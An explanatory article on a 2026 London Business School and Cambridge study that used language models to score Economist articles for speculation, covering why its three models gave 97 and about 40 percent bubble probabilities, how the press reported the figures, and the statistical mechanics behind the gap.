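# Why the London Business School and Cambridge models gave 97 percent and about 40 percent odds of an AI stock bubble

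## What did the study report, and what do its percentages mean?

A speculative bubble is a period when asset prices rise well above what expected profits justify. Examples include the British railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com bubble in internet shares in the late 1990s and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis. Economists find bubbles much easier to identify afterwards than at the time, because nobody can observe expected profits directly. A buyer who pays a very high price for a share may be following a craze, or may have good reason to think the company will earn a great deal.

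In November 2026, economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge published estimates of the probability that shares tied to artificial intelligence were in such a bubble. They used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to score articles from about 170 years of *The Economist*, a British weekly, for signs of speculation. They then fed the scores into three statistical models. For September 2026, one model gave a 97 percent probability of a bubble, and the other two gave about 40 percent.

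Marco Grotteria, an assistant professor of finance at London Business School, co-wrote the study. It is a working paper (abstract number 7709559) on SSRN, an online repository where economists post research before a journal has accepted it. On 25 November the school published an article about it by Grotteria and Othen (2026), *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. According to Techkoll's Swedish news brief *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), the researchers worry that AI shares have risen very fast while companies spend heavily on data centres, and that speculative hopes may account for part of the price.

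### The three readings

The 97 percent comes from a dynamic factor model, a method that explains many series of numbers by one hidden series that carries over from month to month. The Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) identifies the method in *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) and reports that the same model gave 92 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. It puts both alternative models at about 40 percent. None of the press reports that mention the alternatives names them or gives a more exact figure.

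| Model | Reading for September 2026 | Odds of a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model (the headline model) | 97 percent | about 32 to 1 |
| First alternative model | about 40 percent | about 2 to 3 |
| Second alternative model | about 40 percent | about 2 to 3 |

The last column restates the percentages as odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is so divided by the chance that it is not, or p/(1−p) for a probability p. For example, if a train has an 80 percent chance of being on time, the odds are 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4 to 1.

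The gap between the models is larger in odds than the percentages suggest. The headline model makes a bubble about 32 times as likely as no bubble, while the alternatives give odds of three to two against a bubble. The headline model's odds of a bubble are therefore nearly fifty times those of the alternatives. Odds also change the comparison with 2000, because the increase from 92 to 97 percent raises them from 11.5 to 1 to 32 to 1, almost threefold. This close to 100 percent, rounding has a large effect on the odds. Any value from 96.5 to 97.5 percent rounds to 97, and the odds across that range run from about 28 to 1 to 39 to 1.

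### What a probability of a bubble claims

Each reading is the estimated probability that AI shares were in a bubble in a single month, September 2026. It does not measure the bubble's size. A 97 percent reading does not mean that prices were 97 percent too high, or that 97 percent of AI companies were overpriced. A small bubble that left clear traces in the press could in principle produce a higher reading than a huge one that journalists had mostly missed. The technology site Futurism introduced its report on the study, Wilkins (2026), *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, with the claim that "we are almost certainly in a severe AI bubble", but the percentage does not support the word "severe".

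A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often bubbles occur. If the headline model is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 months to which it gives 97 percent fall inside a bubble. For a well-calibrated alternative model that gives 40 percent, the figure is about 40 in 100. In practice, nobody has a hundred comparable months to check. The researchers worked with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries, and neighbouring months of one bubble are too similar to count as separate tests. The result also can't be checked soon, because whether September 2026 belonged to a bubble depends partly on what AI companies earn over the coming years. It also depends on the rule economists use to decide when a bubble starts and ends.

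Whether 40 percent is high depends on the base rate, which is how often something happens overall. A 40 percent chance of rain is high in a town where it rains one day in ten, but low in a town where it rains six days in ten. Techkoll reports that the 40 percent readings are far above their historical average, and Sputnik describes all three readings as high by historical standards. So even under the alternative models, which gave the lower readings, a bubble was much more likely than usual, though still less likely than not.

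In a statement that Wilkins quotes, Grotteria said the press is always crying wolf, so what matters is whether journalists are warning "louder than usual". He thinks they are. All three models are consistent with that remark, but they give different probabilities of a bubble based on the louder warnings.

The models can produce different odds from the same article scores because their specifications differ. A model's specification is the choice of what goes in, how much each input counts, how the model treats the passage of time, and how it turns the result into a probability. Two teachers can similarly give a pupil different grades from the same marks. If the pupil has 90 in the exam and 50 for coursework, a teacher who counts the exam for four-fifths of the grade arrives at 82, and one who counts both equally arrives at 70. If the school awards a distinction at 80, the pupil gets one only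 under the first teacher's weights. The three bubble models also put different weights on the scores, according to Wilkins.

### Bubbles and crashes

A crash is a large, fast fall in prices. Many bubbles end in one, but a bubble can last for years first. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in share prices in December 1996, more than three years before internet shares peaked in March 2000. Even a perfect bubble detector would have given high readings month after month in the late 1990s while investors who stayed in the market kept making money. Recognizing a bubble early can also be ruinous. The hedge fund manager Julian Robertson recognized the technology bubble and closed his fund just before it burst, according to *AI Bubble*, a guide for investors from the Shanghai business school CEIBS.

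Prices can also fall sharply without a bubble. In August 2026, economists at the European Central Bank argued that the way businesses adopt AI makes a significant market fall increasingly likely, according to InvestmentNews' *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026). They said the fall could be severe whether current valuations are rational or speculative. If they are right, AI shares would not have been safe to hold even if the estimated odds of a bubble had been near zero.

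A crash probability needs a time limit, because some crash is close to certain over a long enough period. The bubble readings have no time limit, so the 97 percent is not the chance of a crash. The study also gives crash probabilities with a time limit, and they are far lower. Sputnik reports that, over the history it covers, the financial press implied an average 20 percent chance of a major crash within the next six months, while crashes actually followed 5.7 percent of the time, or about one time in eighteen.

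Techkoll reports that high values of the index preceded weaker returns over the following 12 to 24 months on the Nasdaq, the US stock exchange where many technology companies trade. According to Sputnik, a crash followed every time the index rose above 40 to 50 percent. Sputnik doesn't say how many times this happened or how long each crash took to arrive, and a sample of 22 bubbles probably includes few such cases. Without the timing, the pattern is of limited use to someone deciding what to do this winter. The researchers also point out that identifying a bubble differs from predicting when it will burst.

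A recession is a broad decline in output and employment, which falling share prices may or may not cause. According to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, an article in a subscription newsletter (The Intellectualist, 2026), none of the study's figures measures the probability of an imminent crash or of a wider economic downturn.

### How the numbers reached the public

London Business School's summary of the article by Grotteria and Othen puts the likelihood of an AI bubble at 97 percent, advises leaders to prepare for a crash and leaves out the 40 percent readings. The article's title adds that the bubble is "bursting", which no reading for September could show, though the word fits what happened in the market afterwards. By 27 November the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen about 48 percent from its peak, and the Nasdaq index had also dropped sharply,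 according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Readers therefore saw the September estimate during a sell-off and could easily mistake it for a forecast that was already coming true.

Much of the coverage reported the 97 percent estimate and left out the 40 percent one. 中财网 wrote "as high as 97 percent", which hints at lower estimates, but gave none. The French site Developpez.com put the 97 percent probability of an AI stock bubble in its headline, *Une étude estime à 97 % la probabilité que les actions liées*, and added there that the study pointed to a major crash. A German headline, *97 Prozent Blasen-Gefahr* (2026), had already paired a 97 percent figure from an unnamed study with a crash warning, on a page dated 19 November, six days before the school's article. Wilkins mentioned that there were three models but reported the result of only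 one. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал worked from the Futurism article and went furthest. Its headline, *Професійні вчені довели існування бульбашки штучного інтелекту науковим методом* (2026), says professional scientists have proved that the bubble exists, and its text concludes from Grotteria's "louder than usual" remark that the bubble will burst very soon, although the remark contains no such forecast.

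Other outlets gave both numbers. The Intellectualist took the 40 percent figure from the technology publication Computing. Techkoll took it from the Swedish financial outlet EFN, which had relied on the US broadcaster CNBC. An AI system wrote Techkoll's brief under a human editor. Sputnik explained the 97 percent figure most carefully, calling it the most pessimistic estimate and not a consensus among academics.

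One of the study's figures changed meaning in the retelling. Wilkins gives 94 percent as the probability of a bubble in the run-up to the dot-com crash. According to Techkoll, 94 percent is not a bubble probability but the share of comparisons in which the index was higher in the dot-com bubble than in a normal month. The figure comparable to September's 97 percent is the 92 percent that Sputnik attributes to the same model at the 2000 peak.

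Some facts about the study are better sourced than others. The passages Wilkins quotes from the paper are milder than the school's title. They refer to "significant concerns about a financial bubble" and to indices "at levels that historically have been associated with bubbles". The 97 percent figure comes from the school, in an article under Grotteria's name. The two 40 percent readings, the name of the headline model, the 92 percent for 2000 and the crash frequencies come from press reports. Those reports agree on "about 40", and a copying error is unlikely because they trace back to CNBC and Computing as well as Sputnik. The two readings may still differ, since 38 and 42 percent would both fit "about 40".

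## How are magazine articles turned into a bubble index?

All three models start from the same article scores. Grotteria wrote the paper with Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge (Roush, 2026, *Business journalists and bubbles*, quoting a *Financial Times* article by Toby Nangle). The three economists collected the articles, removed those that did not discuss financial markets, had a language model score the rest and combined the scores by month.

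### The archive and the filter

According to Techkoll, the archive holds nearly 796,000 articles from 1843, the year *The Economist* first appeared, to 2013. That is roughly 390 a month. Wilkins reports that the language model flagged around 468,000 of them as "containing substantive discussions of financial markets". This leaves 59 percent of the archive, or about 230 a month.

*The Economist* now covers elections, wars and science, and probably devotes less than 59 percent of its articles to markets, but in its early decades it was largely a commercial paper. Its full title from 1845 was *The Economist, Weekly Commercial Times, Bankers' Gazette, and Railway Monitor*. Its financial articles from 1850 therefore include more routine notices of prices and dividends than those from 2010. If 20 articles in a month warn of speculation, they make up 20 percent of 100 financial articles but only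 7 percent of 300. An index based on percentages or averages could fall just because the editors printed more routine notices.

The filter also has to handle borderline articles, such as one about the electricity needs of data centres that mentions in a single paragraph that the owners are borrowing heavily. Dropping it would remove some evidence about how companies are paying for the AI boom, but keeping it would add an article mostly about power stations to the average, probably with low scores.

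### Scoring one article

Press coverage gives only an outline of the scoring. 中财网 lists four kinds of language that the researchers used a language model to find: excessive speculation, worries about valuations, warnings from regulators and euphoria among investors. Wilkins mentions the presence of specific financial indicators and the intensity of speculative narratives. Neither names the model or gives the prompt sent with each article or the full list of scores.

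Bybee (2023) used an earlier prompt of this kind in *The Ghost in the Machine*. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked whether each piece of news would increase or decrease a quantity such as the S&P 500 share index. The prompt required an answer of "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain", a confidence from 0 to 1, a size from 0 to 1 and an explanation of fewer than 25 words. For example, given news that US companies would gain access to the Japanese phone market, GPT-3.5 predicted a rise in the S&P 500 because US phone companies would have room to grow. Since each article produced one countable answer, Bybee could subtract the share of "decrease" answers from the share of "increase" answers. He used a random sample of 300 articles a month because OpenAI charged for each request.

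The bubble index instead measures speculation. An invented example is an article from May 1896, during Britain's craze for bicycle shares, reporting that a Coventry tyre maker has offered shares at £1 each, that the public has applied for ten times the number available, and that most applicants plan to sell on the first day. *The Economist* did print similar remarks that year, describing investors as having "no intention of holding whatever they are allotted" if they could sell at a profit (quoted in *Financial History*, 2021).

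The filter keeps the invented article because it is about a share issue. The language model then scores each feature. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores might be 85 for speculation, 50 for worries about valuations, 75 for euphoria and 0 for warnings from regulators, since the article mentions none.

These numbers describe what a journalist wrote, which may differ from what investors were doing. According to Financial History, historians have debated how far the reports of 1896 reflected reality, and surveys of investors give much stronger evidence. It cites Robert Shiller, Fumiko Kon-Ya and Yoshiro Tsutsui, who ran a survey in Japan in 1989, at the peak of the bubble there, and found that 39 percent of institutional investors were advising people to buy shares despite expecting prices to fall in the long term. Nobody ran such surveys in 1845 or 1896, so the index cannot be checked against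 them for most of its history.

At least one of the scores seems to be a crash forecast. In the passage Roush quotes, Nangle writes that the articles "imply" a probability of a major collapse within six months, and that this probability never falls below 12 percent. Its lowest value in 170 years is therefore more than twice the actual crash rate of 5.7 percent.

The researchers attribute this to journalists raising false alarms, but the language model may cause part of it. A model might put the chance of a crash after a dull report on wool prices at 10 percent simply because it rarely gives figures close to zero. The researchers could measure this bias by scoring texts that contain no warning, such as dividend notices. If the bias adds the same amount every month, it does little harm, because it disappears when they compare each month with the index's own history.

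### Combining the scores by month

Because the index uses monthly averages, it responds to how widely the magazine's writers discuss speculation, and one alarming article has almost no effect. If the other 229 financial articles of May 1896 average 20 for speculation, the tyre maker article's score of 85 raises the month's average by about 0.3 points. If 40 of the 230 articles score 85 and the rest score 20, the average rises to about 31.

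How much the index responds also depends on how the article scores are combined. Suppose that 10 of 200 articles score 90 in one month and the other 190 score 10. The average is 14. If the number of high-scoring articles doubles to 20 the next month, the average rises only to 18, because most articles still score 10. But the share of articles above a cut-off of 50 doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

*Narratives to Numbers* (2025) compares the two methods on a different subject, uncertainty about economic policy in American newspapers from 1800 to 1964. Three versions of its index classed each article as either expressing such uncertainty or not, and the correlations between them were 0.84 to 0.98, where 1 means perfect agreement. A version that used the language model's probabilities without a cut-off followed them less closely, which the paper links to dilution. One of the versions with a cut-off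 had a correlation of only 0.33 with an established newspaper index of policy uncertainty between 1900 and 1964. Evidently, two indices of the same thing can differ considerably even before they are used in a statistical model.

It is unclear from press accounts whether the bubble study averaged the scores or counted articles above a cut-off. The three models then use the monthly scores.

### The 22 bubbles

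To test whether high scores indicate a bubble, the researchers need a list of past months that fell within one. Of their 22 bubbles in ten countries, Techkoll names the railway mania, the dot-com bubble and the housing boom. Wilkins quotes a passage from the paper that adds the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among US mortgage lenders in the 1980s and early 1990s. Since that was mainly a banking and property crisis, the list appears to include more than stock bubbles. The coverage does not identify the other 18 bubbles, the people who dated them or the rule they used.

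In the example of the invented tyre article, a high score in May 1896 counts as a success for the index only if the bicycle mania is on the list of bubbles. Otherwise, it counts as a false alarm and makes excited language look like weaker evidence of a bubble.

The start and end months matter too. Someone could date the start of the dot-com bubble to December 1996, when Greenspan asked about irrational exuberance, or to October 1998, when the last and steepest rise began. It could end at the peak in March 2000 or at the Nasdaq's low point in October 2002. These periods range from 18 to 71 months. The later end date would also make the index look more useful than it was. Journalists write a great deal about a bubble once it has burst, so many months after March 2000 would have high scores, too late to warn investors.

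The start and end dates assigned to each bubble also affect how common bubbles appear to be. The archive covers about 2,040 months. If the 22 bubbles lasted two years each and never overlapped, they would fill 528 months, or 26 percent of the total. At three years each, they would fill 792 months, or 39 percent. These figures count a month as a bubble month if any of the ten countries had a bubble. If the researchers counted each month in each country separately, the total would be ten times as large, and bubbles would fill only 2.6 to 3.9 percent of it.

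Some economists use a statistical rule so that the dates depend less on a historian's judgment. Saadaoui (2026), in *When Does Monetary Tightening Deflate a Stock-Market Bubble?*, describes research with William Ginn and Evangelos Salachas on US shares from 1997 to 2023. They start from a measure of how high share prices are relative to dividends. They then apply tests developed by the econometricians Phillips, Shi and Yu for explosive growth in that measure. In simplified form, the tests fit this equation:

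y(t) = a + ρ × y(t−1) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the valuation in month t, a is a constant and e(t) is a random shock. If ρ (rho) is below 1, the valuation tends to return to its average after a shock. If ρ is 1, the effect of a shock lasts but does not grow. If ρ is above 1, the effect grows every month. At 1.05, it grows by 5 percent a month and doubles in about 14 months. Economists repeat the test over many stretches of data. They date the start of a bubble to the month when the evidence that ρ is above 1 becomes strong enough, and its end to the month when that evidence fades.

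Even this rule depends on the choice of valuation measure, so the three economists repeated their main analysis with a second measure, which compares share prices with average past earnings. Saadaoui says only that the measures identify "bubble-like" episodes.

Another weakness of a list of known bubbles is that booms are usually called bubbles only if they end badly. If prices triple and stay high, few people later call the rise a bubble, even though journalists may have written about it with just as much excitement. Bybee avoided part of this problem by comparing steep rises in the share prices of whole industries that ended in a crash with those that did not. Comparing known bubbles with normal months is an easier test, since an index could do well on it by detecting booms of any kind.

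### From 2013 to 2026

The archive that Techkoll describes ends in 2013. Descriptions of the study give a figure of 170 years, which matches the period from 1843 to 2013. An archive running to 2026 would cover 183 years. The September 2026 reading comes 153 months after the end of 2013. Sputnik writes that the researchers built the index from the articles up to 2013 and carried it forward to September 2026. The Chinese verb for "carried forward", 推算, can mean either "calculate" or "extrapolate".

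The researchers almost certainly scored newer articles, as Grotteria's remark about the current volume of warnings also suggests. Extrapolation alone could hardly produce a reading of 97 percent. If the hidden series in the headline model kept 98 percent of its distance from its average each month, less than 5 percent of that distance would be left after 153 months, so a forecast made at the end of 2013 would be very close to the average. If the series kept all of its distance, the forecast for 2026 would repeat the level of 2013, when markets were still recovering from the financial crisis.

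It is unclear which articles they used and whether they rescaled the scores. Later issues of *The Economist* would be the simplest choice, but even these could change the level of the index. The older articles are probably scanned pages in which software has misread some words, while recent ones are clean digital text. The magazine also publishes more articles online than it used to.

A change of publication could have a larger effect. Suppose the monthly score for *The Economist* averages 30, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5, and a newspaper with a more excitable style averages 38 in equally calm months. If the researchers joined the two series without adjustment, an ordinary month in the newspaper would be 1.6 standard deviations above the old average and look like a rise in speculation.

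They could prevent this by measuring the new scores against the new source's own average, but the index would then understate a bubble in the new series. Suppose that ten of the 13 years since 2013 were calm and the last three belonged to a bubble, with scores two standard deviations above the calm level. The bubble would raise both the average and the spread of the new series, so its months would appear only about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The usual solution is to score both sources over several years in which both exist, and then correct for the difference between them.

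Other researchers have also combined sources. Bybee used *The New York Times* to extend his series back to 1900. *Narratives to Numbers* divides each newspaper's share of relevant articles by that newspaper's standard deviation before averaging across newspapers. This stops a newspaper with large swings from dominating the result, but newspapers can still have different averages. A newspaper with an average share of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points contributes 5 on average, while one with an average share of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points contributes 2. If the second replaced the first, the index would drop with no change in the economy. The paper also advises caution about single spikes at either end of its series. September 2026 is at the end of the bubble index, where a mistake in joining the sources would do the most damage.

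The reported scores measure speculation in general, so the link to AI also has to come from the newer articles. Many warnings about cryptocurrencies or government bonds in September 2026 could have raised the index too. The reading is specifically about AI shares only if the researchers selected articles by subject, or if most of the warnings were about AI shares.

### Hindsight in the language model

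Modern language models have been trained on many accounts of the collapse in internet shares in 2000. When a model scores an article from 1999, it may give a high number partly because of those accounts, which the journalist did not have. Researchers call this problem leakage or look-ahead bias. It would make the index look better at identifying past bubbles than it could have been at the time. The model has no later accounts to draw on for September 2026, because nobody knows how the AI boom will end.

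The coverage mentions no test for leakage in the study. Bybee tested for it in his own work by collecting *Wall Street Journal* articles from after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended, and comparing the model's answers with surveys of what people expected. The answers matched the surveys about as well as they had for earlier years, so he concluded that leakage was not the main reason for his results.

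Bybee's test is only partly reassuring for a bubble index. It covered little more than two years at most, since he finished that version of the paper in December 2023. It also measured agreement with people's expectations, and knowing how events turned out is little help in guessing those. A bubble index has to match a list of bubbles that economists drew up afterwards, and knowing the outcome helps a great deal with that. Repeating his test for a bubble index would require several bubbles that began and burst after the language model's training ended, and there are none for a recent model.

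Researchers can also hide names and dates before scoring an article. In the tyre article, they would remove "1896" and "Coventry", but the bicycles and the £1 shares would still reveal the period. Hiding those as well would remove much of what the article says about speculation. A stricter method uses a language model whose training text ends before the bubble. A model trained only on text from before 1996 would have no information about how the dot-com boom ended, though it would probably score articles less accurately because it would have much less training text.

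The researchers' own choices can also introduce hindsight. They knew how every bubble on the list had ended, so they could choose features that had been prominent in those cases, such as euphoria or warnings from regulators. Wilkins calls the language model "specially-trained", which may only mean that the researchers gave it a carefully written prompt. But if they trained it on examples from the 22 bubbles, its success on those same bubbles would be weak evidence that it could recognize a new one.

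The scores for 2026 may contain a different bias. A recent language model's training text does not show how the AI boom will end, but it may include years of argument about whether AI is a bubble. Bybee points out that language models can pick up biases common in their training data. If the words "AI" and "bubble" often appear together in that data, the model might give an article about AI shares a higher score than an equally calm article about shipping.

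If hindsight leaked into the old scores, it could push the 2026 reading up or down. Suppose that, without hindsight, scores average 45 in normal months and 55 in bubble months, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. To keep the calculation simple, assume a 50 percent chance of a bubble before looking at the score. A month that scores 55 then has a 62 percent chance of being in a bubble, and a month that scores 70 has an 88 percent chance.

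Now suppose that hindsight raises the average score for past bubble months to 65 but doesn't affect the scores of 2026 articles. A score of 55 in 2026 now gives only a 50 percent chance of a bubble, because it is halfway between the two averages, but a score of 70 gives a 95 percent chance. Hindsight has widened the gap between past bubble months and other past months, so a score well inside the bubble group looks like stronger evidence than it is.

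## Why does one model give 97 percent and the other two about 40?

All three models start from the same article scores, so their readings differ because each model uses those scores differently. The odds at 97 percent are about 48 times the odds at 40 percent.

Statisticians often measure such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. Evidence that doubles the odds of a bubble adds 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the probability started at 5 percent or at 50. In log-odds, 97 percent is 3.5 and 40 percent is −0.4, a gap of 3.9, or between five and six doublings of the odds.

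The headline model's log-odds rose by only about 1.0 between 2000, when it gave 92 percent, and September 2026. The choice of model therefore makes almost four times as much difference as the choice between those two dates. Allowing for rounding in the percentages, the gap between the models is still between 3.6 and 4.2.

### How the dynamic factor model works

In its standard form, a dynamic factor model links the scores to its hidden series with two equations:

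x(i,t) = λ(i) × f(t) + e(i,t)

f(t) = φ × f(t−1) + u(t)

In the first equation, x(i,t) is score i in month t, such as the average euphoria score, measured in standard deviations from its usual level. The hidden series is f(t). The loading λ(i) (lambda) is how strongly score i responds to the hidden series, and e(i,t) is noise that affects only that score. If euphoria has a loading of 0.9 and warnings from regulators have a loading of 0.5, a rise of 2 in the hidden series should raise the euphoria score by 1.8 and the warnings score by 1.

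In the second equation, φ (phi), normally between 0 and 1, is the share of the hidden series that carries over to the next month, and u(t) is a new shock. If φ is 0.9 and the series is 2 this month, it would be 1.8 next month without a new shock.

Economists estimate the loadings and φ from the scores. They also have to fix the scale of the hidden series, because doubling f and halving every loading would leave the first equation unchanged. They often set its variance to 1, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above average.

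The Kalman filter then estimates the hidden series month by month. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scores form a single series with a loading of 1, that φ is 0.9 and that the estimate for August is 2. The filter first forecasts September from the August estimate, which gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If September's score is 3, it is 1.2 above the forecast, and the filter adds a fraction of that difference to the forecast. The fraction is V/(V+R), where V is the variance of the forecast's error and R is the variance of the noise in the scores. If V is 0.44 and R is 1, the filter adds about 30 percent of the difference, and the new estimate is about 1.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 2.16.

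The estimate for September therefore depends partly on August's scores, and through them on July's and June's. If the score stays at 3 every month, the estimate rises but levels off at about 2.4 instead of 3, because every forecast pulls the series back towards its average.

Economists can also revise past estimates using later scores, which they call smoothing. A smoothed estimate for March 2000 would use articles from April 2000 onwards, when internet shares were already falling. If the researchers smoothed the hidden series, the model's estimate for 2000 used later scores, but its estimate for September 2026, the last month in the series, could not. It is unclear from the coverage whether they smoothed it.

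The hidden series is whatever best explains why the scores move together, and nothing in either equation requires that to be a bubble. During a banking panic, for example, worries about valuations and warnings from regulators may rise together while euphoria disappears. If such episodes dominated the archive, the hidden series would mostly measure alarm, and it would peak after a crash.

Researchers must also choose how to convert a value of the hidden series, such as 2.4, into the probability of a bubble.

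### What is known about the two alternatives

Press reports contain much less detail about the two models that gave about 40 percent. The Intellectualist calls them only "two alternative statistical methods". Apart from the difference in weights that Wilkins mentions, no report describes how they work, so it is unclear whether they carry anything over from one month to the next or how they produce a probability.

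The similar results from the two alternative models may be a clue. The simplest explanation is that the headline model has a feature both alternatives lack. This is weak evidence, though, because models can reach the same number in different ways. One alternative might produce a low index but convert it to a relatively high probability, while the other produces a high index but converts it to a relatively low one.

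Differences in weights, conversion and memory could each produce a large gap. The examples below use invented numbers, not the study's estimates, to illustrate how large.

### Different weights

Suppose each month has five scores. Four measure the kinds of language that 中财网 lists, and the fifth, added for this example, measures talk of heavy borrowing. In one month, speculation and euphoria are each four standard deviations above average, worries about valuations are one above, and the other two are average.

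| Score | Value in the month | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Loading that would give the unequal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Euphoria | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Worries about valuations | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Warnings from regulators | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Heavy borrowing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| **Index** | | **1.8** | **3.3** | |

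A common way to turn an index z into a probability p is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that never goes below 0 or above 100 percent. It is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of p = a + b × z

The intercept a is the log-odds when the index is at its average, and the slope b is how much each additional standard deviation adds. With an intercept of −3 and a slope of 1.4, an index of 1.8 gives 38 percent, and an index of 3.3 gives 83 percent. Both cases use the same articles, scores and curve.

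Changing the weights moved the log-odds by 2.1, a little over half the gap between the study's models. No set of weights could produce 97 percent in this example, because a weighted average cannot exceed the highest score, 4, which the curve converts to 93 percent.

The weights matter only because the five scores differ. If all five were 1.8, both sets of weights would give 38 percent. If regulators and borrowing scored 4, valuations 1 and the other two 0, equal weights would still give 38 percent, but the unequal weights would give 9. For the weights to explain the study's gap, the scores weighted most heavily in the headline model must have been unusually high in September 2026 compared with the rest. The coverage does not report individual scores.

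A dynamic factor model can easily produce lopsided weights. If the scores and the hidden series all have a variance of 1, and the noise in each score is independent, a score's weight is proportional to λ/(1−λ²), where λ is its loading. A score with a high loading gets a large weight both because it responds strongly to the hidden series and because it contains little noise. In the table, the loading for euphoria is about twice the loading for warnings from regulators, but its weight is eight times as large.

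Scores that move together get larger weights, but they may not be the ones that best identify bubbles. For example, if regulators rarely warned of a bubble but were almost always right when they did, their warnings would still get a small weight because they would seldom rise and fall with the other scores.

### Different conversions to a probability

Two models can also give very different probabilities for the same index value. The table below uses two logistic curves with an intercept of −3, one with a slope of 0.865 and the other with a slope of 2.16.

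| Index, in standard deviations above average | Probability with the gentle slope | Probability with the steep slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 | 11 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 22 percent | 79 percent |
| 3 | 40 percent | 97 percent |

The curves give the same probability in an average month, but at three standard deviations from average they reproduce the study's gap exactly, even with identical weights. Both curves rank the months in the same order, so a test that checks only whether bubble months rank above normal ones gives both the same score.

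Researchers normally get the slope by fitting the curve to past months that they have classed as bubble or normal. The further apart the index puts the two groups, the steeper the curve. If the index follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the formula is:

log-odds of p = starting log-odds + d × z − d²/2

Here d is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average bubble month and the average normal month. z is how far the current month lies above the average normal month. The starting log-odds give the chance of a bubble before anyone looks at the index.

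Results from the study suggest how much d can vary. Techkoll reports that the index was higher in the bubble month in 74 percent of comparisons for all bubbles, and in 94 percent for the dot-com bubble. Under the bell-curve assumption, those figures correspond to d values of 0.9 and 2.2 standard deviations. For a month three standard deviations above normal, with a starting chance of 7 percent, a d of 0.9 gives a 43 percent probability of a bubble and a d of 2.2 gives 83 percent. The starting chance was chosen so that the lower result would be near 40 percent. A curve fitted to bubbles like the dot-com boom could therefore give a far higher probability for the same index reading than a curve fitted to all 22 bubbles. The coverage does not say that the researchers fitted any of the models that way.

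Any such slope is uncertain because there are so few bubbles. If each of the 22 bubbles counts as one independent observation, the distance of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.2 and a 95 percent range of roughly 0.5 to 1.3. In the same example, the 43 percent reading could then be anywhere from 22 to 63 percent, a range that is lost when a model's result is reported as a single figure.

The top of the curve is the hardest part to fit. Sputnik reports that several of the study's measures were close to or above their level at the peak of the dot-com bubble, so few past months resemble September 2026. A logistic curve still gives a precise probability there, but that probability depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and on months with much lower scores.

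The starting chance can also differ between models. Counting bubbles country by country, rather than across all ten countries together, lowers it tenfold, for example from 26 to 2.6 percent. That drop is 2.6 in log-odds, two-thirds of the gap between 97 percent and about 40 percent. It would help explain the gap only if the three models counted bubbles differently.

Some researchers define a bubble without the logistic curve, as any month in which the hidden series is above a cut-off. The probability then depends on how precisely the filter has estimated the series. In the filter example, the estimate settled at 2.4, with a standard error of 0.55. The probability that the series is above the cut-off is 97 percent if the cut-off is 1.4 and 43 percent if it is 2.5.

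There may be no single correct cut-off. *Narratives to Numbers*, a study of economic policy uncertainty in old American newspapers, applied three cut-offs to the same model scores. A cut-off of 0.40 favoured finding as many relevant articles as possible, 0.74 favoured avoiding false alarms, and 0.45 balanced the two aims. An article with a score of 0.6 counts as relevant at 0.40 and 0.45 but not at 0.74. A regulator who fears missing a bubble and an investor who fears selling too early could likewise have good reasons to choose different cut-offs.

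### Different treatment of time

Suppose a model starts from a 10 percent chance of a bubble, and one month's articles are 1.5 times as likely to appear in a bubble as in normal times. This weak evidence raises the probability only to 14 percent. But if the next month's articles are equally suggestive, the model can multiply the odds by 1.5 again. After twelve such months the probability is 93.5 percent, and after fourteen it is 97 percent.

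A model that used only the latest four or five months would still give odds between 36 and 46 percent. A difference in how many months the models use could therefore be enough to produce odds close to those in the study, even though no single month contained strong evidence.

This calculation is too generous, partly because it assumes that a bubble, once under way, never ends. If bubbles last two years on average, a model should allow for a 1 in 24 chance each month that the bubble has just ended. With that allowance, and a small chance each month that a new bubble starts, twelve months of the same evidence give 84 percent. The probability levels off at about 91 percent however long the warnings continue. For it to level off at 97 percent, each month's evidence would have to favour a bubble by about 2.4 to 1.

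The calculation also assumes that each month's evidence is independent, but journalists often repeat themselves. Suppose an AI company borrows $20 billion in March to build data centres. If a magazine reports the loan that month, profiles the lender in April and discusses the interest payments in May, one loan keeps the scores high for three months. A columnist who thinks AI shares are too expensive may also make the same argument all year.

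Repeated errors can remove most of the effect. If half of each month's error carries over to the next month, twelve months with the same score contain as much information as 4.7 independent months, and the probability after a year is 42 percent instead of 93.5. If 80 percent of the error carries over, the year contains as much information as 2.2 independent months, and the probability is 21 percent. A permanent bias in the language model, such as giving high scores to any article about AI, would make every month's score wrong in the same direction, and adding more months would not correct it.

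Memory has a more limited effect in the dynamic factor model, because the level of its hidden series fades instead of building up without limit. Even so, memory makes a long run of warnings stand out. In the filter example, where the noise and the hidden series each have a variance of 1, a single month's score of 3 is 2.12 standard deviations above average. If the score has been 3 for a year, the filter's estimate is 2.92 standard deviations above its own average, because noise moves the estimate less than it moves the monthly score. The logistic curve with an intercept of −3 and a slope of 1.4 converts these to probabilities of 49 and 75 percent.

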